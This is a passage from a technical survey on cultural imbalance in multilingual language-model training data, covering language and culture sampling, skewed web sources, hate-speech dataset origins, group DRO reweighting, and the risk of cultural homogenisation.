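To save computation, Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of the other languages. English therefore made up about 11% of the sample and each of the others about 1%. They weren't testing language balancing, but their sample is close to what equal sampling produces.

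A few countries, led by India, still accounted for a disproportionate share of the cultural text, while most appeared rarely. The 50 most frequent places were mostly in Asia and Europe, with only one each in Africa, South America and North America.

Much of this probably comes from counting by language. India has many languages with a large presence on the web, and each adds another 10,000 documents to a sample like this, while Spain and all of Spanish-speaking America share one set of 10,000. Counting by language favours the Nordic countries over the Spanish-speaking world in the same way.

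Sahu and colleagues also list the most common places for six of the languages. Each percentage is a share of the cultural documents for which the model named a place.

| Language | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73.4% | Turkey 2.9% | Eritrea 2.4% | China 2.0% | Germany 1.3% |
| Arabic | Egypt 18.7% | Saudi Arabia 10.8% | Morocco 5.7% | Iraq 4.8% | Syria 4.7% |
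| English | United States 18.1% | India 8.3% | United Kingdom 4.5% | Australia 4.4% | Canada 3.4% |
| German | Germany 63.3% | Austria 8.8% | Switzerland 5.8% | Italy 1.8% | France 1.6% |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74.1% | Portugal 10.7% | United States 1.3% | Spain 0.7% | France 0.7% |
| Spanish | Spain 31.5% | Mexico 13.5% | Argentina 12.5% | Colombia 4.5% | Chile 4.0% |

A country can dominate a language's text and still be underrepresented for its population. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal but only seven times as much Portuguese text, so Portugal has more text per person. Spanish is more clearly lopsided. Spain has fewer than one in ten Spanish speakers but nearly a third of the located text. Colombia has more people than Argentina but about a third as much text.

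Such imbalances matter only if countries that share a language write about different things. Al Ghussin and colleagues tested this by sorting the topics of each country's documents into 14 cultural categories and measuring the distance between countries on a scale from 0 to 1. Random halves of the same country's text were usually less than 0.002 apart. Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart in Arabic, and India and the United States were 0.071 apart in English. The gaps were smaller between the country pairs compared in Spanish (0.035) and Portuguese (0.028).

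The categories are unreliable. Two people who sorted the same topics agreed only a little more often than chance, and the software matched their joint decision in only 22% of cases. But when the researchers scrambled the labels at this error rate a thousand times, all the gaps remained well above the noise. This is good evidence that the countries' texts differ, but much weaker evidence of how much.

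### Why equal shares leave the tail in place

The earlier formula for a group's share of the corpus explains this pattern. For a place c, counting only cultural text with a known place, it reads

P(c) = Σ P(ℓ) × P(c | ℓ).

Equal sampling gives every language the same share of the data, P(ℓ). It picks documents within a language without regard to where they come from, so each culture's share of that language's text, P(c | ℓ), stays the same apart from random variation.

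If a corpus consists of the six languages in the table, and each supplies one sixth of the located cultural text, Brazil's share of that text is at least 74.1% ÷ 6, or about 12.4%. Germany appears under both German and Amharic, so its share is at least (63.3% + 1.3%) ÷ 6, or about 10.8%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Country | Share of the six-language mixture, at least |
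|---|---|
| Brazil | 12.4% |
| Ethiopia | 12.2% |
| Germany | 10.8% |
| Spain | 5.4% |
| United States | 3.2% |
| Egypt | 3.1% |
| Mexico | 2.2% |
| Portugal | 1.8% |
| India | 1.4% |

These figures are illustrative lower bounds because they leave out text about a country in any language where it isn't among the top five places. Even if India came a close sixth in each of the other five languages, its total would be only 3.4%, while Ethiopia, with about a tenth of India's population, would still have at least 12.2%.

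The figures also depend on which languages are in the mixture. India came first in the real CulturaX sample but ranks near the bottom here because English is the only one of its languages among the six. A developer who samples languages equally still has to choose which languages to include.

P(c) is a weighted average of place c's shares in each language, so it can't exceed the largest of those shares. Mexico's largest share is 13.5%, in Spanish, so no mixture of these six languages can raise Mexico above 13.5%. Reaching that level would require dropping the other five languages, which would leave Spain with 31.5%.

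The same reasoning explains another of Sahu and colleagues' findings. They added languages one at a time, starting with English and then going from largest to smallest. The number of places kept rising, but the proportion of text with cultural content soon stopped increasing. That proportion is also an average over languages, so a new language raises it only if its own proportion is higher than the existing mixture's, and each addition has less effect as the mixture grows. The number of places can't fall when a language is added, and a country described once counts as much as one described ten thousand times. Adding languages does bring in more places, but the rising count is little evidence that the text represents them evenly.

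*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found something similar in a collection of captioned images. When the sample contained equal amounts of French, German, Spanish and Japanese instead of English, different countries appeared, but economically prominent ones still made up a substantial share of the places mentioned.

Language balancing can make cultural bias worse for some places. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 66.5 million English documents in FineWeb with Caribbean web addresses, compared with 3.6 million in the region's other main languages. If a developer cuts the share of English to make room for other languages, most of the Caribbean's text is cut too.

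### Uneven sources within a language

The mix of places represented in a language's text is the average of the mixes in its sources, such as a newspaper archive or a collection of scripture, weighted by how much text each source supplies. A source that supplies most of the text therefore largely determines the language's mix.

Small languages usually have little text about their speakers' own cultures. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 70% of its dataset's 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible ones. A Bible translation can teach a model a language's grammar and much of its vocabulary, but it describes the ancient Near East, so the model learns almost nothing about how today's speakers marry or what they argue about. Giving such a language an equal share of training mostly means training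 the model on the same scripture more often.

Lsjbot, a program created by a Swedish academic, wrote most of the Wikipedia articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Most of them are short entries on species and places around the world, generated from databases. Hardly any reflect what Cebuano speakers know or care about.

Machine translation also produces text in a language that its speakers didn't write. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 language–country pairs whose text came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a "content farm", a site that publishes machine-translated pages in bulk. These are only 1.4% of the pairs they analysed, so they don't show how common machine translation is in the whole corpus. In 34% of the pairs, though, a single site supplied more than half the documents. Sahu and colleagues argue that translated training data adds languages to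 a dataset but doesn't add cultural diversity unless someone adapts the content.

State media are another major source. Li and colleagues found that they supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, compared with 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, which have more web text from other sources. More than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages come from outlets under government control. The share is also high in Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Māori (6.8%), but all of those pages come from editorially independent broadcasters. Counting sources alone would not show this difference, which probably matters a good deal for what a model learns about politics.

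Filters change the mix further before anyone balances the text. Hershcovich and colleagues cite the same audit of C4 that found a skew towards American institutions. It also found that filters meant to remove slurs and obscene words disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including African Americans and LGBTQ+ people. The remaining text is all still English, so a count by language would not detect this.

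Language filters may have a similar effect. Penedo and colleagues drop documents when their software isn't confident enough about the language. For Swahili, the confidence threshold that produced the best model removed almost 65% of the documents. Much of that was probably noise or text in other languages. But people in many countries, including India and Nigeria, often mix languages in a single post, and such text is likely to get low confidence scores. An audit should therefore count the text from each cultural group before and after filtering, to show whether the filter removed a larger share of one community's text than another's.

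Publishers can also change the mix. Li and colleagues found that the share of English-language state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the increase comes from applying 2025 classifications to every year, since the American agency that runs Voice of America had only recently been classified as government-controlled. With the 2022 classifications, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, which began in late 2024, to independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. An audit of an older copy of the web can therefore be badly out of date even if each language's share of the text has barely changed.

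### Country skew in hate-speech datasets

Sources and sampling decisions also skew smaller, hand-labeled datasets. Tonneau and colleagues studied hate-speech datasets made from Twitter posts in English, Arabic and Spanish. Culture matters in identifying hate speech because a word can be harmless in one country and abusive in another. For example, one abbreviation of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan but a slur in Britain.

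The researchers identified each author's country from the coordinates attached to a post. If there were none, they used a Google service to convert the location in the author's profile to a country. When they checked a sample by hand, 92% to 96% of the conversions were correct. Most people who posted in English were in the United States or Britain. Jordan dominated the Arabic posts, and Chile and Spain dominated the Spanish ones. Relative to how many people speak each language there, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had too few English posts, Egypt, Algeria and Iraq had too few Arabic posts, and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru had too few Spanish posts.

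The causes differed by language. In English, the countries' shares closely followed their shares of Twitter users in general, with a correlation of 0.99, so Twitter's user base explains most of the ranking. The correlation was only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic, where researchers had often chosen a country on purpose. For the largest Arabic dataset, researchers had looked for users in Jordan, and for one Spanish dataset, they had searched for Chilean expressions. Searching for Chilean expressions makes sense for a dataset about Chile, but it becomes a problem when someone later combines the datasets and treats the result as Spanish in general.

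The people who label the posts can come from different countries than the people who wrote them. Tonneau and colleagues mention that in one English dataset, 48% of the paid annotators were from Venezuela. None of the English datasets they surveyed reported the origins of both the posts and the annotators. Most of the Arabic and Spanish datasets did, and in those the origins at least partly matched.

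These results cover only the authors whom the researchers could locate. They found a country for 52% of the posts in the Arabic datasets, 27% in the Spanish ones and 8% in the English ones. Some posts had disappeared, some datasets' creators hadn't shared the identification numbers, and some users gave locations such as "Planet Earth". People in some countries may also be more willing to say where they live. The English figures in particular could be inaccurate, but the missing locations would have to follow a very unusual pattern for a dataset that appears to be dominated by Americans and Britons to actually represent India.

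## Reweighting training data by culture

Once an audit has shown how a language's text divides among cultural groups, developers can change that division by reweighting, which makes existing texts count more or less in training without adding new ones. They can sample some texts more often or increase how strongly those texts affect each update to the model. Either way, they first have to decide what to make equal.

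### Three meanings of "equal"

Portuguese is an example of how much this choice matters. In the web sample that Sahu and colleagues labelled, 74.1% of the located cultural text in Portuguese described Brazil and 10.7% described Portugal. If a developer counts only these two countries, Brazil's share is 87.4% and Portugal's is 12.6%.

One idea of fairness is to give Brazil and Portugal half the total weight each. Portugal's text would then count about 4.0 times as much as before, and Brazil's 0.57 times. Another is to weight each country by population. Brazil's 2022 census counted 203 million people and Portugal's 2021 census counted 10.3 million, so Portugal would get just under 5% of the weight, and its text would count 0.39 times as much as before.

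If Portugal and Brazil get equal shares of the training data, there is about twenty times as much text per Portuguese person as per Brazilian. One reason to still use equal shares is that Portugal has its own laws, schools and wedding customs, and its smaller population doesn't mean they can be described in a twentieth of the text. But Brazil, with 203 million people, has more regional variety to describe. Shares based on population treat people equally, but they may leave a small country with too little text for a model to learn much about it.

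The calculation also depends on which countries the developer includes. Portuguese is an official language in nine countries. One of them, Angola, has more than 30 million people but isn't among the five places that Portuguese text describes most, so its share is at most that of France, which is fifth with 0.74%. To give all nine countries equal shares, the developer would have to count text about Angola at least twelve times as much as before and text about Brazil about 0.13 times as much.

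A third option is to aim for equal performance and adjust the amount of text to reach it. *BLEnD* (2024), a test of knowledge about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, found a performance gap between two countries that use the same language. A developer with this target would keep shifting weight towards text from the country where the model scores lower until the gap closed.

Counting texts doesn't show what share of the training data each culture should get. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognition models on sets of six languages, with one hour of recordings for each language. In one set, a standard model had an average error rate of 26% across the languages but 90% in Japanese. Similarly, in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021) found no direct relation between how much text a language had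 and how well their model predicted it by the end of training. Korean had the most text in one group of eight languages but stayed difficult throughout training, while Hindi had little text and soon became easy.

A developer can achieve equal performance by making the model worse for everyone it served well. The usual remedy is to maximize performance for the worst-served group instead.

These targets conflict, so calling a corpus "balanced by culture" is uninformative unless the developer also names the target and lists the groups.

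### Sampling by culture within each language

Hershcovich and colleagues point out that methods for balancing languages could also work inside a single language, for example to represent English-speaking communities more fairly. For sampling, this takes one more step. The developer first sets each language's share and then divides it among the language's cultural groups. If group c has n_{c,ℓ} tokens in language ℓ, its share of that language's text can be

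P(c | ℓ) = n_{c,ℓ}^β / Σ n_{k,ℓ}^β,

where the sum runs over the groups k in that language. This is the formula for sampling languages with a separate exponent, β, and lower values again mean more even shares. At β = 0.3, Brazil would get 64% of the Portuguese text and Portugal 36%, so Portugal's text would count 2.9 times as much as before.

Repetition is less of a problem when reweighting by culture than when balancing languages, at least for languages with a lot of text. Suppose a model would otherwise read only a third of the available Portuguese text. If text from Portugal is given four times its original weight, the model reads it about 1.3 times, which does no harm. Text from Angola, at twelve times its original weight, would be read about four times, and at that point the benefit of repetition starts to fall quickly.

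Missing labels make the method much less effective. The web-address labels in *FineWeb-CLaR* identified a country for only 26% of documents. If a developer splits the labelled Portuguese text equally between Brazil and Portugal and leaves the rest alone, Portugal's overall share rises from 12.6% to about 22%, assuming the unlabelled text has the same mix. The developer might believe the two countries are equally represented when Brazil still has more than three times as much text.

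Balancing groups inside each language doesn't balance them across the whole corpus. With equal language shares, Iceland would still have roughly twenty times as much text as Mexico. To avoid this, developers can set each country's share of the whole corpus first and derive the languages' shares from those. They can also give a language a larger share when it has more speakers or more cultural groups.

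### How group DRO works

With sampling, developers choose each group's share of the training data in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead adjusts these shares during training, based on how well the model performs on each group.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts its training text, and a small group barely affects that average. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

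min_θ max_g L_g(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g. The same objective can be written with a weight q_g for each group, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1:

min_θ max_q Σ q_g L_g(θ).

The two versions are equivalent because the weights that make the sum largest put everything on the group with the highest loss. Moving all the weight at once would make training jump from group to group, so the standard algorithm, which Shiori Sagawa and others published in 2020, moves it gradually:

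1. The computer measures the model's loss on recent text from each group.
2. It multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small number that sets the speed of the change.
3. It divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, then starts again.

Suppose three countries start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5, and η is 0.5. The multipliers are exp(1.0) = 2.72, exp(1.25) = 3.49 and exp(1.75) = 5.75. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of about 0.23, 0.29 and 0.48. The third country now has nearly half the influence on training, even if it supplies a tiny part of the corpus.

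If the losses stayed the same, the third country would have 90% of the weight after five rounds. Developers use a much smaller η. Bartelds and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.0001, and at 0.001 the same shift would take 2,500 rounds. The losses also change as the model learns, and the model should improve on a country that receives more weight until another country has the highest loss.

This can happen often. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) treated each data source as a group and tracked which one had the highest loss while models learned from sample answers. The source with the highest loss changed 41 times per 1,000 training steps on average, and between 3 and 124 times in individual experiments. Their algorithm trains on one source at a time, so its record of the others goes out of date. To correct for this, it gives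 extra priority to sources it hasn't checked recently.

Developers can run part of the procedure on a small model. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoReMi, that runs group DRO on a small model and uses the resulting weights to set the pretraining mixture. DoReMi's groups are domains of text, but the same mathematics can be applied to countries.

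### What happened when researchers tried it on languages

The experiments that Hershcovich and colleagues cite in support of their proposal mostly used languages as groups, and plain group DRO did poorly in them. Zhou and colleagues trained models to translate German, French, Tamil and Turkish into English, with German making up half of the training data and Turkish 4%. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better).

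| Training method | German | French | Tamil | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | 29.98 | 30.32 | 15.81 | 19.85 | 23.99 |
| Language sampling, best setting | 29.25 | 31.60 | 16.31 | 21.89 | 24.76 |
| Plain group DRO | 26.72 | 29.13 | 15.78 | 21.89 | 23.38 |
| Zhou and colleagues' version | 29.67 | 31.75 | 16.48 | 22.33 | 25.06 |

Plain group DRO improved results for Turkish, but no more than ordinary sampling did, and it worsened results for German and French. It didn't improve results for Tamil, the language with the lowest score.

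Zhou and colleagues illustrate a problem with the Group DRO objective by comparing two models on three languages. The first has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, and the second has a loss of 1.0 on each. Group DRO selects the second because its worst loss is slightly lower, although its loss is ten times higher on two of the languages. If the groups were cultures, a developer would give up most of what a model knows about Spain and Mexico for a tiny improvement on Bolivia.

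Their own version limits how far the weights can move from the languages' shares of the training data. In the example, with equal starting shares and a moderate limit, the third language's weight can rise from a third to at most about 54%. The first model then has a weighted loss of 0.64, compared with 1.0 for the second, so the method chooses the first. Between passes through the data, they also changed how often the model saw each language, because changing how strongly each example counted disrupted training.

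In *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021) applied the worst-case idea to models that learn to adapt to a new language from a few examples. They tested the models on labelling parts of speech in 14 languages and answering questions in 8, many of them from small or endangered language families. Average performance rose modestly but consistently, while results for the worst language were mixed. The mixed results are a little disappointing for a method designed around the worst case, though the test languages differed from the training languages.

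Ponti and colleagues also tried minimising the average loss while keeping every language's loss below a fixed limit. Applied to cultures, this would guarantee each group a minimum standard without requiring equal performance, which may be closer to what many developers want.

The results for group DRO in *On Language Models for Creoles* (Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) were worse than Hershcovich and colleagues suggest when they cite the paper as finding no benefit. Lent and colleagues trained models on Nigerian Pidgin, Haitian Creole and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In some runs they used only Creole text and grouped the sentences by which other languages a program detected in them. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using cultural groups within one language, since a Singlish speaker from a Chinese background may phrase a remark differently from one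 with a Malay background.

In those runs, the standard model for Nigerian Pidgin predicted a hidden word correctly 73.7% of the time, and the group DRO model 63.6%. Lent and colleagues also ran group DRO with all the text in a single group, and that model scored only 64.3%. With one group, the weight is always 1, so the objective is the same as in ordinary training. Most of the ten-point gap must therefore come from another difference in how they trained the models. They suggest that group DRO failed because Creoles vary less than expected, but this can't explain why it also failed with a single group.

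Models trained with text grouped by detected language were slightly worse at guessing the hidden word than models trained with random groups, but they scored better on a measure that covered every word in a sentence. On tasks such as labelling parts of speech, the standard and group DRO models scored almost the same. Lent and colleagues reported only overall scores, so their results don't show whether the worst-served speakers gained anything.

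More recent work has improved the method considerably, at least for speech. Bartelds and colleagues compared three kinds of training in 14 settings. Plain group DRO increased the average error in all 14, and in seven it also increased the error for the worst language. Their revised method, CTC-DRO, reduced the worst language's error in every setting and the average error in 13. In the best case, the error for Cantonese fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, a relative reduction of 47.1%. But a system that gets half the characters wrong is still hardly usable, and the average error across the six languages in that setting was much lower, at 18.8%.

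Other researchers now use group DRO or related methods in language models, though for different groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems by difficulty. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, sort sentences by the kind of social bias they might involve, such as gender or religion. They report much less bias in older BERT-type models, with little loss of performance. This is encouraging for Hershcovich and colleagues' proposal, but it doesn't show that the method works when the groups are cultures.

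### Why group DRO fails

Group DRO treats a higher loss as a sign that the model serves a group worse, but this often isn't true. In Bartelds and colleagues' experiments, longer recordings tended to have higher losses. One set included many long recordings in Spanish, so plain group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognised best.

Text has a similar problem. Some of it is inherently harder to predict, which adds loss that neither more training nor better knowledge of the culture can remove. If Peru's text comes mainly from forums and Spain's from official notices, the model's loss will be higher on Peru's text, because people on forums change the subject, joke and misspell words.

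The weights should depend on the excess loss, the part of the loss that further training could remove. Suppose the lowest achievable losses for the three countries in the earlier example are 1.8, 1.9 and 3.4. Their excess losses are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and one step gives weights of about 0.32, 0.38 and 0.30. The third country, which received nearly half the weight before, now receives the least.

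Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so researchers must estimate it. Zhou and colleagues used the loss of a model they had trained in the ordinary way, and subtracted that. Bartelds and colleagues had no reliable estimate for speech and made two changes instead. First, they compared batches of recordings with about the same total length. Second, they made a group's weight grow more slowly the larger it already was, by multiplying it by exp(η × loss / (weight + α)), where α is a constant that controls the effect. When they removed the second change, one model's average error rose from 24.3% to 97.9%. That change keeps one group from dominating training, but it doesn't identify which losses are misleading.

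Noisy text causes a related failure. Garbled pages and pages in the wrong language are hard to predict, so group DRO gives more weight to groups that contain many of them. Foroutan and colleagues found that sampling more from very small languages brings in noisy text, and group DRO could make this worse. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* mentions discarding some of the examples with the highest losses as a remedy. This is risky for cultural balance, because a post that mixes English with Yoruba may also have a high loss, and the filter would then remove the kind of text that the developer wanted to give more weight.

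Small groups can have the opposite problem, because a model that reads the same few texts many times can memorise them. The group's training loss then falls and group DRO gives it less weight, even though the model may still do badly on new text from that culture. Measuring loss on text held out of training would avoid this, but it leaves less of the small group's text to train on.

Memorisation can also increase a group's weight, depending on how researchers estimate the excess loss. For translation from English, Zhou and colleagues based their estimate on a model trained with languages sampled almost equally. Some languages had only a few thousand sentences, and the model fitted them perfectly. Its loss on them was so low that any other model's excess loss looked large, so the method gave these languages too much weight. The average score fell from 22.21 to 21.37, slightly below the 21.46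 achieved with raw shares. With four languages that had more text, the same kind of estimate worked better than the alternative.

Even without memorisation, a small sample may represent a culture badly. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that such methods usually assume the training data represents each group accurately. They instead train the model for the worst plausible version of each group's data, as well as for the group it handles worst. They tested this with a small network on financial data, which is very different from web text.

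The method also depends on how pages are labelled. If a program labels Bolivian pages as Peruvian, they count towards Peru's loss, and the model's poor knowledge of Bolivia may not show up. Even with correct labels, Group DRO protects only the groups on the developer's list, so a model could do well on Brazil on average but badly on Brazil's Indigenous communities. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that demographic labels only partly reflect culture.

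It isn't clear that CTC-DRO would work with as many groups as cultural balancing needs. Bartelds and colleagues mostly used six languages at a time. With 18 languages and equal amounts of data, CTC-DRO still reduced the error on the worst-performing language by about 9%. But *FineWeb-CLaR* has 6,332 language–country pairs with enough text to analyse. CTC-DRO trains on one group at a time and updates its group weights only after training on every group, so it would need at least 6,332 batches for each update.

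### The experiment nobody has published

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains matched models on language-balanced and culture-balanced text and compares how well they serve different cultures. Hershcovich and colleagues' central proposal, to balance cultures using the methods for balancing languages, has therefore not been tested in this way. The studies of translation and speech show what can go wrong with the algorithms, but they can't show whether a model would learn more about Angola if Angola's text were given more weight in training.

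The nearest controlled test found is in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026), which further trained three families of existing models on equal-sized subsets of text. The researchers chose the subsets by linguistic features rather than by culture. Selecting text this way could improve results on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms, but only when the researchers had checked the relevant feature against random selection. The best features differed between models and languages, which suggests that a rule for choosing text that works for one model may not work for another.

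Sahu and colleagues tested whether training on more cultural text helps even when the cultures in it aren't balanced. They selected the 15% of 3.1 million training examples that their labels marked as cultural, and continued training a finished multilingual model on them. Its accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points on a test of social norms, and fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD and 5.0 points on mathematics. Selecting text for its cultural content evidently isn't enough. But most of these examples were translations of English prompts, so they may have contained little about other cultures that was new to the model.

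Portuguese would be a good language for the missing experiment, because both Brazil and Portugal have plenty of web text. Researchers could train one model on the two countries' text in its existing proportions and another on equal amounts from each country, without repeating any text. They would also need to match the mix of sources between the countries. Otherwise the second model might handle Portugal better only because Portugal's text contained more newspapers and fewer shop pages.

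Until someone runs such a test, sampling with fixed shares and a moderate β is a safer choice than group DRO for a developer who wants to balance cultures. Others can check the shares, and a noisy group can't gain weight unnoticed during training. Language sampling with a well-chosen setting also beat plain group DRO in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. The improved versions of group DRO may eventually do better for cultures too, but they would first need a reliable way to tell a culture the model knows badly from one whose text is simply hard to predict.

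## Shared knowledge and the risk of cultural homogenisation

Reweighting changes how much a model learns from each culture's text, but the model also applies what it learns from one culture to questions about others. Hershcovich and colleagues write that, ideally, methods such as sampling or group DRO would let a model learn knowledge common to all cultures from the well-documented ones while representing minority cultures equally. Overemphasising this common knowledge risks cultural homogenisation, in which one culture's knowledge, values or style becomes the default for everyone and the differences between cultures disappear.

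A model can learn from other countries' text that a dropped glass of juice makes a mess, which is one of their examples of nearly universal common sense, but it needs Bolivian text to learn how Bolivians marry. Training text doesn't label which knowledge is shared and which is specific to a culture. A model that carries over everything from American text will get the physical facts right but describe Bolivian weddings incorrectly, while a model that carries over nothing will be able to answer very few questions about physics in Quechua.

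### Which knowledge is universal

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) offer a working distinction between universal and culturally adaptive knowledge in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*. Questions about universal knowledge, such as what percentage of the human body is water, should have the same answer in every language. Culturally adaptive knowledge covers things that exist everywhere but vary in their details with local norms or regulations, such as emergency numbers. A developer can therefore tell the two apart by checking whether the right answer to a question changes from place to place.

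Physics passes this test, although how people state it can depend on where they live. The relation between air pressure and boiling point is the same everywhere, but water boils at 100 °C only near sea level. In La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, it boils at around 88 °C. Writers in low-lying countries leave out "near sea level" because their readers rarely need it.

Many countries have a school year with a long break, but the dates vary. Spanish pupils start in September and Argentine pupils around March, because both countries put the long break in their own summer. A developer can at least look up the right dates for each country.

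Questions about wedding customs have no single right answer even within a country, because the customs depend on religion, region, money and the couple's taste. Some customs also look universal because they have spread. Brides now wear white in many countries that recently imported the custom from Europe, so a developer who only checked whether most places agree might count the white dress as universal knowledge. Texts from different cultures may agree because people discovered the same thing independently or because they copied the same source.

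Even tests of supposedly general knowledge require a lot of local knowledge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects that developers have long used to compare models. According to *Global MMLU* (2024), 28% of its questions require knowledge of a particular culture, place or dialect, and 86.5% of those, or about 24% of the whole test, concern Western culture. Nearly three quarters of the Western questions require knowledge of the United States.

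Labelling questions one at a time helps, but annotators sometimes disagree. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three native speakers labelled each of 500 test questions in five languages by the kind of knowledge it required. All three chose different labels for 23 questions. For 10, the majority's view on whether the question was culturally sensitive didn't fit the majority's knowledge label. Most questions are probably not borderline, although these counts leave out cases where two annotators outvoted the third.

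*MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, used GPT-4o to find culturally sensitive questions. GPT-4o flagged many more than human experts did, often because a question mentioned religion or a particular region. *MuBench* excludes every question it flagged. This makes comparisons between languages fairer, but a test whose questions all have the same answer everywhere can't detect homogenisation.

### How one answer becomes everyone's default

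Homogenisation doesn't require any preference for the majority in the training method. Suppose people ask in Spanish when the school year starts, and the training text contains two answers. With invented numbers, 80% of the texts say September and 20% say March, and nothing in them indicates the country. If the model gives September the probability p and March the probability 1 − p, its average loss is

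L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this function is −0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8. The loss is therefore lowest, at about 0.50, when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. An even split would give a loss of 0.69, and a 99% probability for September would give a loss of 0.93.

So far the model has kept both answers, but the minority's answer can disappear when the model has to pick one. If it always picks the most likely answer, everyone gets September, which is right for Spaniards and wrong for Argentines. If it picks at random according to its probabilities, Argentines get the right answer 20% of the time. Developers often choose something in between. For example, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 turns 80/20 into 94/6.

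Reweighting can change which answer is most probable. If each text that gives March as the answer counts w times, the model's probability for March becomes 0.2w / (0.8 + 0.2w).

| Weight of the March texts | Probability of September | Probability of March | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | September |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | September |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 8 | 33% | 67% | March |

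The two probabilities add up to 1 at every weight. A model that samples its answer from them is right for Spaniards with the first probability and for Argentines with the second, so its average accuracy over the two countries is always 50%. A model that picks the most likely answer is right for one country and wrong for the other, which also averages 50%. Reweighting therefore only moves errors from one country to the other. Reducing the total requires information about which country the question concerns.

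The derivation assumes that the model gives one answer, but a model could also give both dates or ask where the user lives. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of their questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt didn't mention a country.

Models also fall back on a foreign default when the language of the prompt hints at the user's culture. Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it said orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly said green. They then tested seven models with questions that had an American option and a local one. The models usually chose the local option at least 10 percentage points more often in English with the country named than in the local language without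 it. The gap reached 68 points for one model in Bengali. Part of such a gap may reflect weaker Bengali, but adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gaps. The models evidently had much of the local knowledge, but the language of the prompt alone wasn't enough to make them use it.

### What happens when models share more between languages

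Han and colleagues measured the trade-off in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. They applied four methods of cross-lingual alignment, which makes a model process the same content more similarly in different languages. They tested universal knowledge with Global MMLU's translated academic questions and local knowledge with BLEnD's questions about everyday life. They removed country names from the BLEnD questions so that the model had to infer the country from the language.

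Averaged over six languages, all four methods raised accuracy on the academic questions by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points but lowered it on BLEnD. One method trains the model to answer in the language of the question while drawing on its ability in English. It raised academic accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy on BLEnD's local questions by 3.4, the largest loss of the four. Answering in the user's language evidently doesn't protect local content. When a BLEnD question in another language included an American or British answer, the models chose that answer more often after training.

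Three of the methods used 6,000 examples machine-translated from English, so the losses might come from the examples' English-speaking outlook rather than from alignment. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth method also lowered BLEnD scores and involves no training. It shifts the model's internal numbers towards their values for English questions.

The tests measure this trade-off imperfectly. If Global MMLU keeps MMLU's American questions, some of the gain in "universal" knowledge may be better knowledge of the United States. For Spanish, Han and colleagues used only BLEnD's questions on Spain, so a model that answered correctly for Mexico got no credit. Their measure of localisation rewards a model for assigning each language to one country, the same assumption that causes problems within Spanish.

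The researchers recovered part of the lost local knowledge by shifting the model's internal numbers towards the values they take when a question names a country. This shift worked best later in the model's computation than the shift towards English did, and applying each at its best stage improved both scores. The most strongly aligned models improved least, and Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural nuance is permanently lost. Their evidence shows only that this technique couldn't recover it.

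An older experiment suggests that training on several languages can also keep cultures distinct. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) turned World Values Survey questions into 237 fill-in-the-blank statements, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work". They had small versions of mT5 choose between two words for each blank in 13 languages, and treated the answers in each language as its cultural profile. They then trained the models further on passages from the Bible or the Quran, using 10,000 sentences either in one language or split equally between Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian.

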